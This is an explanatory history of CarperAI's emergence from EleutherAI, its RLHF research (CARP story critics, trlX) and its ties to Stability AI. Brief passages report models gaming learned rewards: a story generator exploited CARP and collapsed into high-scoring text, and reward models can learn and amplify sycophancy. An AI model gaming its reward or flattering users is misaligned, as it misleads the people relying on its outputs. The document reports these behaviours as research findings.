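# How CarperAI grew out of EleutherAI and joined Stability AI in 2022

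## What was CarperAI, and what did it come out of?

CarperAI was an open research lab for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Louis Castricato, a researcher at Brown University, began building it in mid-spring 2022, when OpenAI had just used RLHF to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. Castricato came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research community that ran on a public chat server. That October, *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper he co-wrote, described CarperAI as a research lab within EleutherAI. Castricato recalled in a podcast interview, Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, that CarperAI joined Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, shortly after forming.

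### EleutherAI up to early 2022

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020, according to EleutherAI's own history page. They opened a server on the chat platform Discord for anyone who wanted to help reproduce GPT-3 in the open. GPT-3 was OpenAI's new model, with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's interface, and for a long time they had to join a waitlist first. The server was originally called LibreAI, but its members soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. Phang and colleagues wrote that most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and that nobody was paid.

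The members had little money, so they used donated hardware, starting with Google's TPU chips, which Leahy could already use for free. On New Year's Day 2021 they published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, because OpenAI had not released its own. A day later they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company, would supply the graphics processors for a model the size of GPT-3. In return, they would thank CoreWeave prominently and publish the model's weights (its trained parameters). In March 2021 they released two small models they had stored for months, under the name GPT-Neo, and were surprised at how many people wanted them. They released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, later that year.

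EleutherAI (2021) argued for openness on safety grounds. It held that companies have a financial reason to play down the risks of their models, and that outside researchers could study those risks only if they had large models of their own.

The 20-billion-parameter model took about a year of work, including months of waiting for hardware during a global chip shortage. EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B at the start of February 2022, asking readers to forgive the remaining bugs ("hey, we do this in our free time"), and put the weights online on 9 February, free to download under a permissive license. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of no larger dense autoregressive model with public weights ("dense" means that the model uses all its parameters for every word, "autoregressive" that it writes one piece of text after another). On seven standard language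 tasks, EleutherAI (2022) reported an average accuracy of 49.3 percent, against 54.0 percent for DaVinci, the largest GPT-3 model on OpenAI's interface. The team later found that a bug in the code that merged the model's files had lowered its scores. Still, GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth of GPT-3's size, so EleutherAI had not yet reached its original goal.

### The lull of April to July 2022

EleutherAI's members ran out of free time in the spring of 2022. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI put April to July 2022 under the heading "identity crisis", and its members admitted they had sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Former leaders had left for new employers, and those who stayed active were mostly working on projects that other groups organized. People wanted to be where the activity was, so each departure made the next more likely.

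The most visible departure was to Conjecture, a London company for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Conjecture (2022) introduced the company on 8 April, though the retrospective puts its official launch in March. Leahy and Black founded it with Gabriel Alfour, and most of the early staff were EleutherAI alumni. They made it a for-profit company funded by venture capital because they expected this to let them grow fastest. Investors included Nat Friedman, the Collison brothers and Sam Bankman-Fried. EleutherAI had usually worked in public, but Conjecture made non-disclosure the default because its founders worried that some findings could be dangerous. Leahy also complained that volunteers will not do the boring work that makes up much of a large research project.

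Gao and Ben Wang, who had worked on GPT-J, left for OpenAI. Stability AI hired most of those with experience in image generation, and that research gradually moved off the server even though the company let them publish it openly. Stella Biderman stayed but put much of her effort in mid-2022 into BigScience, another open collaboration.

The common problem was that contributors were unpaid. Phang and colleagues described volunteers who started a project with enthusiasm, then quietly did less, delivered late or did not deliver at all. Biderman concluded that EleutherAI was in effect teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. She spent the summer planning how to turn the community into a non-profit institute, which was established in early 2023. When EleutherAI announced the institute, it likewise said that most contributors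 could not keep up frontier research on top of a forty-hour job.

That announcement also listed three groups that had left to start their own organizations: Conjecture, the medical AI group MedARC, and Castricato's CarperAI. Castricato, too, had begun to find it limiting to run research from a single Discord channel. He also wanted to pursue a specific technique, the RLHF that OpenAI had applied to GPT-3.

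### How RLHF works

A model such as GPT-3 learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to answer questions well. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the prompt as a random webpage might.

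Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, offers a way to correct this. But nobody can write down a formula for a good explanation. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the modern solution to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 that people compare behaviors and that the goal be inferred from their choices. Researchers later tried this on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summaries of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to a broad range of written requests.

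OpenAI started with supervised tuning. It hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

Then the contractors judged the models' own answers. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine of them. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, so ranking collects comparisons quickly. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a language model with its last layer removed so that it puts out a single score r for a prompt and an answer. For every pair, training lowers this loss:

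−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it converts the gap between the two scores into an estimated probability that a human would pick the chosen answer. The loss is near zero when the chosen answer scores far higher and grows when the other answer scores higher. Adding ten points to every score would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

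In the last step people drop out of the loop. The supervised model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm with the name Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) shifts the model in small steps toward answers that score well. PPO maximizes the average of

r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π₀ the probability under the supervised model it started from. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A model free to chase the score would end up producing whatever text the reward model happens to overrate.

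To illustrate both formulas, suppose the Moon question has only two possible answers. A is two plain sentences for a child, and B is a lecture on gravity. A contractor picks A. Early in training, the reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1. A's score minus B's is −0.5, σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training pushes the scores apart until A has 2 and B has 0. The difference is then 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13.

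For the PPO step, suppose that the supervised model gives answer A 20 percent of the time, and set β to 1.

| How often the model gives A | Average reward | Divergence from start | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the starting model) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 65% | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

The optimum is at about 65 percent. A model that always gave A would get the most reward, but its total would be slightly worse than if it had never been trained. With β at 0.5, the optimum moves to 93 percent. A real model chooses among vastly more possible answers, but the trade-off is the same.

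### What InstructGPT showed

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that they were now the default on its interface; the full paper came out in March. The result that drew the most attention was that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors chose InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

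The tuning also took little computing power. Ouyang and colleagues put the PPO run for the largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training.

InstructGPT learned the preferences of contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, and to save money, the researchers had only one contractor judge most comparisons. The preference result still seems fairly solid, since a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. But it measures only what such contractors like, not whether the answers are true or safe. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests the researchers used. It sometimes went along with false premises, and it hedged on simple questions, perhaps because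 the instructions had told contractors to reward humility. Tuning also lowered scores on some academic benchmarks. The researchers called this drop an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

Since 2022, preference training has become one standard stage among several, alongside supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Over-optimization of the reward model remains a known weakness. Another is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. People tend to prefer answers that match their own views, and both *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describe how a reward model can learn this bias and training can then strengthen it.

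In early 2022, outsiders could do little to investigate such problems because OpenAI had published its training method but not the models. People with API access could send InstructGPT a prompt and read the reply, but they could not inspect the weights, retrain the reward model on a different group's preferences, or change β to see what went wrong. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how the contractors' instructions shape a model's behavior, which requires retraining. CarperAI complained in its launch announcement that models of this kind were "locked behind APIs" or unreleased, and so of limited use to most academics, hobbyists and smaller companies.

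By then EleutherAI had publicly released GPT-NeoX-20B, a large model that could predict text, and the tuning step needed little compute compared with the training EleutherAI had already done. Yet Castricato, who had finished a project on preference learning at EleutherAI in late 2021, saw nobody in open source trying to build an equivalent of InstructGPT. He started CarperAI to fill that gap and make RLHF usable by any academic or commercial lab.

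## How did research on judging stories lead to an RLHF lab?

Castricato came to RLHF from research on stories. Training a program to write fiction requires a way to tell good writing from bad. In 2021, automatic scores such as ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference version, were easy to game, and human readers cost too much to consult at every step of training. At EleutherAI, Castricato led a small group that trained a model to judge stories in place of human readers. He also wanted to train story generators against such a model, but the open software for doing so barely worked. He and a colleague set out to repair it, and CarperAI grew partly out of that work.

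### CARP, a model that matches critiques to passages

*Cut the CARP* (Matiana, Smith and colleagues, October 2021) presented a model that stands in for a reader. The model, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), takes a passage of fiction and a critique and scores how well the critique fits the passage. It does not write text itself.

CARP's design comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CARP has two encoders, networks that turn a text into a list of 2,048 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. One processes passages and the other processes critiques. Training turns each passage's arrow toward that of its own critique and away from those of critiques people wrote about other passages.

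The researchers trained on 2,048 pairs at a time, so each passage had one right critique and 2,047 wrong ones. For passage i the loss is

−log [ exp(τ · s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · s(i, j)) ]

where s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between passage i and critique j (1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles) and τ is a scaling factor that the model learns. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right critique. The same loss also runs in the other direction, from each critique to its passage.

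If a batch holds two pairs and τ is 10, a passage with a similarity of 0.4 to both critiques gives a fraction of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, which is no better than chance. If training raises the similarity with the right critique to 0.6 and lowers the similarity with the wrong one to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

The training data held more than 80,000 unpublished stories with 1,378,696 critiques, each attached to a specific passage. Critics often quote the line they are complaining about, so the model could have matched critiques to passages by their shared words. To prevent this, the researchers masked quotations of four words or more and replaced names with generic ones. They also removed about 75,000 pairs with almost no content, such as critiques that read only "lol". The writers did not want their stories made public, and the sites that hosted them did not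 want to be named, so the researchers left control of the dataset with those sites. This kept outsiders from checking what biases CARP had picked up, although the lab that later grew out of this line of work was devoted to openness.

Matiana and colleagues trained CARP at three sizes, with 58 million, 252 million and 715 million parameters. On held-out pairs, the largest correctly matched passages with comments 17.6 percent of the time. Exact matching is difficult because a comment like "Show, don't tell" could apply to thousands of passages.

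To test whether CARP's scores matched people's judgments, the researchers recruited 200 participants and collected seven short stories from colleagues who were unfamiliar with CARP. Each participant read three stories and picked the critiques that applied from a list of nine, which ranged from "This kind of drags on" to "Could use more visual imagery". The researchers then compared the distribution of votes for each story with the distributions of scores from CARP and from three versions of EleutherAI's much larger GPT-J.

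CARP matched the human votes more closely than GPT-J did, and larger versions of CARP did better. At the largest size, the cosine similarity between its scores and the votes reached 0.9 in some cases. The weakest GPT-J version was the one the researchers had tuned on the same critiques, so the training data alone does not explain CARP's better results. The human votes were probably reliable, since each story had about 86 readers. But seven stories are a small sample for conclusions about fiction in general, and all of them had to be short because CARP could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

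### The critic as a reward

A score for how well a text fits a description can serve as a reward. OpenAI's reward model had learned one fixed standard for scoring text from contractors' rankings. With CARP, a user could write the preference as a sentence, such as "This is really exciting", and score any text against it without collecting new rankings.

Castricato told Interconnects that he was at first interested in critiques only for evaluation, but had also experimented with PPO in 2021. His preference-learning project at EleutherAI ended late that year, but work on CARP continued. EleutherAI opened a code repository, *magiCARP* (2021), on 19 December and was still changing it the following September. The repository's instructions included the line "Preference learning coming soon!"

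The results appeared in October 2022 in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022), which listed CarperAI as the affiliation of Castricato and two of his co-authors. The researchers first tuned a 750-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple five-sentence stories about everyday events. Then they gave it the first five tokens of a new story, let it write up to 60 more, and used CARP to score how well the continuation matched the chosen preference. PPO adjusted the model toward higher scores, with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point. A run of 20,000 steps took about an hour on one graphics processor, partly because the researchers retrained only the model's last two layers.

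Training the generator with CARP did not work reliably. For some preferences, the generator exploited CARP by finding text that scored well and collapsing into producing it. For others, it learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues traced both failures to CARP's scores, many of which were in the middle of the range. PPO relies on differences in score between continuations, and CARP often scored them nearly the same.

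To fix this, they replaced the open-ended score with a choice among a few distinct categories. To find the categories, they took CARP's arrows for the critiques in the dataset, flattened them to two dimensions and ran an algorithm that looks for dense clusters. It found 91 and left about half of the critiques unassigned. The researchers read samples from each cluster and labeled the clusters by hand, merging duplicates (two neighboring clusters were both about humor) and discarding those they could not interpret. For their experiments they kept six that lay far apart: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.

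They then retrained CARP to sort passages into these categories, using a technique called Context Optimization (CoOp). Normally a person writes the critique that CARP compares with the story, and the score depends on the wording. CoOp replaces the written critique with numbers learned during training, which it feeds to the critique encoder. Most of these numbers are shared by all the categories, and the rest are specific to one category. About 1,000 examples per category were enough.

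CARP CoOp improves on the original CARP by widening the gap between the scores of different texts. Suppose the original CARP gives a vivid continuation 0.31 for imagery and a flat one 0.27. That small difference gives PPO little to learn from. CARP CoOp has to divide its probability among six categories, and might put 0.9 on imagery for the vivid text and 0.1 for the flat one. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the two texts get −0.11 and −2.30.

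A separate version of CARP CoOp classified a story's main character as good, neutral or evil. The critiques rarely mentioned this, so the researchers had the language model GPT-J write and label 17,157 short passages, starting from an existing collection of moral stories.

For the final test, 25 people each read 44 story segments and chose the label that best described each one. The researchers compared four ways of steering a story. One, GeDi, uses a second model to shift the generator's word probabilities toward a topic. Another was to state the preference in the prompt for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model more than 20 times the size of the tuned GPT-2. The table shows how often readers picked the intended label.

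| Method | Topics | Character alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 0.371 | 0.561 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, prompted | 0.489 | 0.460 |
| GPT-2 tuned on CARP | 0.533 | 0.506 |
| GPT-2 tuned on CARP CoOp | 0.615 | 0.675 |

Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time on topics and 33 percent on alignment. If the random draw split the segments evenly, each topic figure is based on roughly 180 readings and each alignment figure on roughly 90. With samples this small, plain CARP's lead over GPT-NeoX-20B could easily be luck. CARP CoOp's lead is less likely to be chance, though GPT-NeoX-20B did better on religious stories. The topics also favored the method, because the researchers had picked ones that CARP separated well, and they described their results as an upper bound of sorts.

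Castricato and colleagues tested whether readers recognized the trait the researchers had aimed for in a story. They didn't ask which story readers liked, although they wrote that people preferred their system's stories to the larger model's. One CARP CoOp sample for imagery has a creature "pinwheeling its obscene body over feet and head", which is full of imagery but not obviously good writing. InstructGPT's contractors, by contrast, had judged which answer was better overall.

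Still, the experiment contained most of what an RLHF project needs: a learned reward, a generator that exploited it, a repaired reward and a test with people. Like InstructGPT, it showed that a small tuned model could do better than a much larger untuned one. Castricato lacked software that could do this with models much bigger than GPT-2.

### From a copy of TRL to CarperAI

The obvious tool was TRL, a library by Leandro von Werra for training language models with reinforcement learning. He wrote it to reproduce an early OpenAI experiment, and people first used it to make small models write text with a chosen sentiment. Castricato told Interconnects in 2024 that when he tried TRL in 2021, it was "an abandoned library that was very buggy", though he added that he meant no criticism of von Werra.

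Model size was also a problem. PPO uses the model being trained, a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how far the trained model has drifted from it, and a reward model that is often about as large. GPT-NeoX-20B takes up about 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three models of that size need 120 gigabytes before training begins. The largest graphics processors in common use at the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a library for models of this size has to spread them over several processors.

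Castricato and Alex Havrilla, a researcher at Georgia Tech, therefore copied TRL's code to add support for DeepSpeed, Microsoft's software for dividing training among many processors. They intended to merge their changes back into TRL. "We had no visions of like Carper or anything like that," Castricato recalled. But they came to think that the library needed a full rewrite before people would want to use it, and they designed the new version around their computing cluster at EleutherAI. They then thought that other organizations could run the same software on their own clusters, and they founded CarperAI as a lab built around it.

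In this account, the tool came first and the lab was almost an afterthought. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, however, the lab began in mid-spring 2022 with a plan to make up for the lack of an open InstructGPT.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. A broken library explains what Castricato worked on, and the lack of an open InstructGPT explains why others might want it. Each account has some independent support. On 10 October 2022 the lab opened a public repository, CarperAI's *BigModelName* (2022), for experiments with InstructGPT and a list of open research questions, which fits the plan EleutherAI described. In a footnote to the story paper, Castricato and colleagues credited TRL for the reinforcement learning, so he had evidently worked with that library before he had his own.

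The order of events is less certain because Castricato gave no dates for the copying or the rewrite. If he had no lab in mind when he and Havrilla copied TRL, either they copied it before mid-spring 2022 or EleutherAI dated the founding too early. EleutherAI published its account within about a year of the events, while Castricato was speaking from memory two years later, so mid-spring 2022 is the better date for the decision to start a lab. The lab's earliest public trace is a text-retrieval model, CarperAI's *carptriever-1* (2022), which a contributor updated on 6 September with a note that the organization had changed its name.

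The name CarperAI very probably comes from CARP, but this is an inference, because neither Castricato in the interview nor EleutherAI in its retrospective explained it. The group often punned on CARP, as in "magiCARP" and "carptriever", and a carper is someone who constantly finds fault, which suits a lab that began with a model of critics.

### What trlX could do

The rewritten library was called trlX. Its public repository dates from 3 October 2022. In the middle of that month, CarperAI announced a coalition to train an open instruction-following model and said it had released trlX the week before. It described trlX as the first public implementation of RLHF that could train models with billions of parameters.

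Users could supply any function that scores a text. CarperAI's instructions, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, use the example of a function that counts how often the word "cats" appears. A reward model trained on human rankings would also work, and so would CARP.

An early version of the instructions lists GPT-type models of up to 20 billion parameters, the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, and two training algorithms, PPO and Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL). ILQL works "offline", from a fixed collection of texts that already have scores. The model learns to estimate, for each possible next word, how much reward the finished text is likely to earn, and uses these estimates to adjust its choice of words. It doesn't have to write new text during training, which saves a lot of time. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) found that with PPO, writing text can take up to ten times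 as long as updating the model. Castricato thought that hardly anyone else in open source was using ILQL before trlX included it.

The team soon overhauled the code. In the notes to version 0.2, CarperAI introduced "Hydra" models to address the memory problem. The model in training and its frozen reference copy share their lower layers, so only the upper layers are duplicated. CarperAI reported a speed 20 times that of ordinary PPO. Havrilla and colleagues later tested the idea on a simple task, writing text with a given sentiment. They found that freezing about half the layers did not lower the best reward and, with large models, saved nearly half the memory.

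The lab's launch announcement had named academics, hobbyists and smaller companies as the intended users, but Castricato told Interconnects that he had designed trlX from the beginning for businesses with perhaps a thousand processors and their own engineering team. Interest in RLHF soared when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Many of the newcomers were bloggers and other individuals who wanted help with models of 400 million parameters, while he was training one of 40 billion. He admitted that "we almost weren't positioned" to benefit.

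Later versions of trlX supported both more limited hardware and larger models. CarperAI added LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. By combining LoRA with frozen layers, Havrilla and colleagues could tune medium-sized models on a single consumer graphics card. For models of up to 20 billion parameters, trlX used Accelerate, a Hugging Face library that distributes training over several processors. For larger models, it used NVIDIA's NeMo framework, which can also split individual layers between processors. CarperAI (2023) released the first NeMo support on 22 February, for ILQL only, and added PPO later.

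By December 2023, Havrilla and colleagues had reported training models of up to 70 billion parameters. They also repeated an earlier OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. More than 70 percent of the time, people chose summaries from PPO models with 6 and 20 billion parameters over those from models with only supervised tuning. ILQL did slightly worse but used a fraction of the compute. TRL had meanwhile gained its own DeepSpeed support, the one feature Castricato and Havrilla had originally meant to contribute.

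## Why did CarperAI join Stability AI, and whose lab was it?

CarperAI designed trlX for large clusters of graphics processors, which few open research groups could afford. Stability AI had such a cluster and lent it to groups like EleutherAI. CarperAI probably joined the company in 2022 to use it, although Castricato gave no reason when he later recalled the move. In October the lab promised an open counterpart to InstructGPT, but the model apparently never came out. People close to the project disagreed about whether the lab belonged to EleutherAI or Stability AI.

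### What Stability AI offered

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, ran Stability AI. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion for free, and according to Stability AI (2022), more than 200,000 developers had downloaded it by 17 October. That day the company announced that it had raised $101 million in a round led by Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. Fortune (2024) put the company's valuation at $1 billion. The median technology startup at the same "seed" stage is worth about $12 million.

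Stability AI had trained a model on 4,000 A100s, Nvidia's leading data-center chip at the time. That August, Clark (2022) pointed out in *Import AI 300* that very few labs had even 1,000 of these chips.

In *Emad Mostaque*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview that November, Mostaque explained how outsiders could use the cluster. Stability AI supported EleutherAI for language models, LAION for images and Harmonai for music. An active member of one of these communities could get anything from a single A100 to 500, depending on the project's quality. Applications to public supercomputers took six to twelve months. Stability AI also provided jobs, benefits and equity for communities that were becoming independent foundations, such as EleutherAI. Stability AI's contracts let its researchers open-source whatever they made unless both sides agreed otherwise.

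Some of this support had no commercial purpose yet. Mostaque said there was "no business logic" to funding OpenBioML, a community for machine learning in biology, except that it was useful. Stability AI backed the group with a cluster of more than 5,000 A100s, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI invests in artificial intelligence for biomedicine*. OpenBioML's projects included generating DNA sequences and predicting how proteins fold. Mostaque expected to pay for such work with revenue from images, audio and video, which he considered by far the most lucrative part of the business.

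### Why CarperAI joined

Castricato told Interconnects in February 2024 that CarperAI joined Stability AI "shortly after" he and Havrilla had created the lab, when "all the stability stuff started happening". The interviewer, Nathan Lambert, had suggested that Stability AI pulled the lab in "probably with the promise of compute", adding that he was saying this so that Castricato wouldn't have to. Lambert knew the field well, but his guess is weak evidence because Castricato neither confirmed nor corrected it.

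The lab's plans are better evidence. Castricato said that his team typically used about 100 graphics processors to run PPO on models of 70 to 100 billion parameters. Training a model of that size from scratch, as CarperAI soon planned to do, takes much more. In spring 2022 researchers at DeepMind had recommended about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token:

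6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second. If each reaches 40 percent of that, 100 of them would need about a year and a half, and Stability AI's original 4,000 would need two weeks.

Still, CarperAI already had access to a cluster at EleutherAI, and Castricato said that some of EleutherAI's processors came from Stability AI. He was speaking of 2024, but if the same was true in 2022, CarperAI may have been using Stability AI's hardware before it joined the company.

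Salaries may also have mattered, since EleutherAI had struggled to keep unpaid contributors. Stability AI hired the leaders of another EleutherAI offshoot, the medical AI community MedARC. In *Leaving Stability AI*, a former employee recalls that the company made Tanishq Abraham a research director, and that he then set up MedARC's Discord server. Abraham offered the former employee a full-time job leading open projects on AI and neuroscience. Castricato also worked at Stability AI, but he didn't tell Interconnects that pay drew him there.

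Neither side appears to have published a joining date, a sum or a contract. CarperAI began in mid-spring 2022, and by November Mostaque was calling it one of his company's labs, so it joined between those dates. Castricato's "shortly after" suggests it joined early in that period.

### The planned open InstructGPT

CarperAI announced its main project on Wednesday 19 October, two days after Stability AI's funding news. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* implies the date. CarperAI promised a "chinchilla-optimal" language model, trained with DeepMind's recommended ratio of text to parameters. The lab would tune it with RLHF and release it openly, to do for instruction-following what Stable Diffusion had done for images.

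EleutherAI and Multi, a startup that used language models to automate office work, would train the model. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and Humanloop, a startup that specialized in adapting models to feedback, would help collect the human judgments. Hugging Face would host the finished model and work on demonstrations and evaluation tools. Stability AI had no stated role, though it was included in the list of organizations at the end.

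Humanloop's chief executive, Habib, presented the same project as a partnership with Stability AI in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*. He wrote that CarperAI would train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer, and he mentioned neither EleutherAI nor Multi. The two accounts are consistent if EleutherAI's engineers were to do the training on Stability AI's machines, but neither CarperAI nor Habib said so.

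The work had probably not got far. One line of CarperAI's announcement described the model in the past tense, as if training were over, but the rest used the future tense. The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3* reported that the team was still looking for volunteers.

CarperAI and Habib both justified the project on safety grounds, in the same words. They named misinformation and social bias as risks of language models and wrote that RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks". The best public evidence at the time, OpenAI's testing of InstructGPT, supports about half of that claim, since InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3 but was no less biased. Made-up facts are also only one source of misinformation. People can ask a model for propaganda, and one that follows instructions better may write it more readily.

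In 2024 Castricato was much more cautious. He told Interconnects that researchers were "very, very far" from understanding which preferences lead to which behavior in a model. He had trained several models on the same RLHF data, leaving out a different random tenth each time. The models behaved differently, but he found the differences extremely hard to measure and could almost never tell which missing examples had caused them. If he was right, a lab could hardly promise that its preference data would reduce a particular risk.

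### What came out instead

There is no sign that CarperAI ever released the 70-billion-parameter model. In April 2023 Stability AI still complained of a lack of open models that combined instruction tuning with RLHF. CarperAI's Hugging Face page lists 14 models. The lab has updated ten of them since the end of December 2022, and the largest of those ten has 13 billion parameters.

Nobody seems to have explained publicly what happened to the plan, but technical trouble may have contributed. CarperAI used different software for the text-generation and learning steps of PPO, so it had to keep copying the model's changing weights from one program to the other. Castricato didn't think the team had ever found an efficient way to do this at the largest scale. He recalled that something like 80 percent of the processing time was spent on CPU work rather than GPU work.

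The plan also fit poorly with Mostaque's priorities. A few weeks after the announcement, he told Weights & Biases that language models were "less impactful" than image models because they had already been fairly good. "We don't train giant models," he said, citing the smallest InstructGPT as proof that size mattered less than people thought. In February 2023, Meta introduced its LLaMA models, whose weights soon leaked. Anyone who wanted an open instruction-following model could now start from those weights and skip the most expensive step.

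CarperAI did that with StableVicuna, which Stability AI announced on 28 April 2023. The model has 13 billion parameters and builds on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had tuned for chat. The team followed OpenAI's three stages and used trlX for the reward model and PPO. It used three public datasets with about 517,000 comparisons instead of collecting new human feedback. About two-thirds of these comparisons came from a Stanford collection of people's preferences among answers to questions on 18 subjects, from cooking to philosophy. Most of the rest were Anthropic's comparisons of how helpful and harmless an assistant's answers were.

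For the supervised stage, the team used about 490,000 examples from OpenAI's models, along with conversations written by human volunteers. CarperAI, which had set out to give researchers an alternative to OpenAI's closed models, was now partly imitating their output. The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce* warned that training chatbots on text from other chatbots can reinforce their errors and biases.

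The volunteer conversations came from OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Stanley (2023), one of its contributors, announced that it had released its dataset and first models on 15 April. StableVicuna therefore came after other open models of its kind that could follow instructions, but Stability AI claimed only that it was the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF.

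Calling StableVicuna "open-source" overstated its openness. CarperAI published only the difference between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users had to apply to Meta for the original weights and add the two together. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, Meta never disclosed LLaMA's training data, and CarperAI didn't publish its code for training StableVicuna. Researchers could still inspect and retrain the model, which they could not do with InstructGPT. But the license ruled out commercial use, so small companies, one of the groups CarperAI had promised to help, could not build products on it.

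In July 2023 Stability AI and CarperAI released two larger models, first called FreeWilly and then renamed Stable Beluga. The second had 70 billion parameters, the size of the model promised in October, but it was a tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. According to Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023), the researchers tuned the models on 600,000 synthetic examples, following a method from Microsoft. They used only supervised tuning, without RLHF, which had been the reason for founding the lab. Stable Beluga 2 was clearly still a capable model, since it ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models on 27 July.

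| | Planned model | StableVicuna | Stable Beluga 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2022 | April 2023 | July 2023 |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| Starting point | From scratch | Vicuna, a tuned LLaMA | Llama 2 |
| RLHF | Yes, with newly collected feedback | Yes, with existing public data | No |
| Terms | Open source | Non-commercial | Non-commercial |

### Whose lab was it?

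People involved with CarperAI described its status in at least five ways within ten months.

| Date | Source | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2022 | CarperAI | A lab "within the EleutherAI research collective", its "parent org" |
| About October 2022 | Habib | "a subsidiary of Stability" |
| November 2022 | Mostaque, to Weights & Biases | "our representative contrastive learning lab" |
| Early 2023 | EleutherAI | One of three groups that had left to start their own organizations |
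| July 2023 | Stability AI | "its CarperAI lab" |

Most of these descriptions are compatible. EleutherAI was the community that CarperAI came from and still worked with. Stability AI employed Castricato and was to supply the computing power for the lab's biggest project. The European Open Source AI Index's description of CarperAI as a team "spun out of EleutherAI" also refers to the lab's origin, not its funding.

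The boundary between the two organizations was also unclear in 2022. EleutherAI was an informal community that Stability AI supported, and Mostaque said in November that his company wanted to "spin that out" as an independent body. He could regard a lab within EleutherAI as part of his own network. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute. The Decoder reported that Stability AI was now only one of its funders, alongside Hugging Face, CoreWeave and others. Once EleutherAI had a formal staff and board, it was easier to say who was outside it. EleutherAI counted CarperAI among the groups that had left, though the lab itself may have changed less than EleutherAI did.

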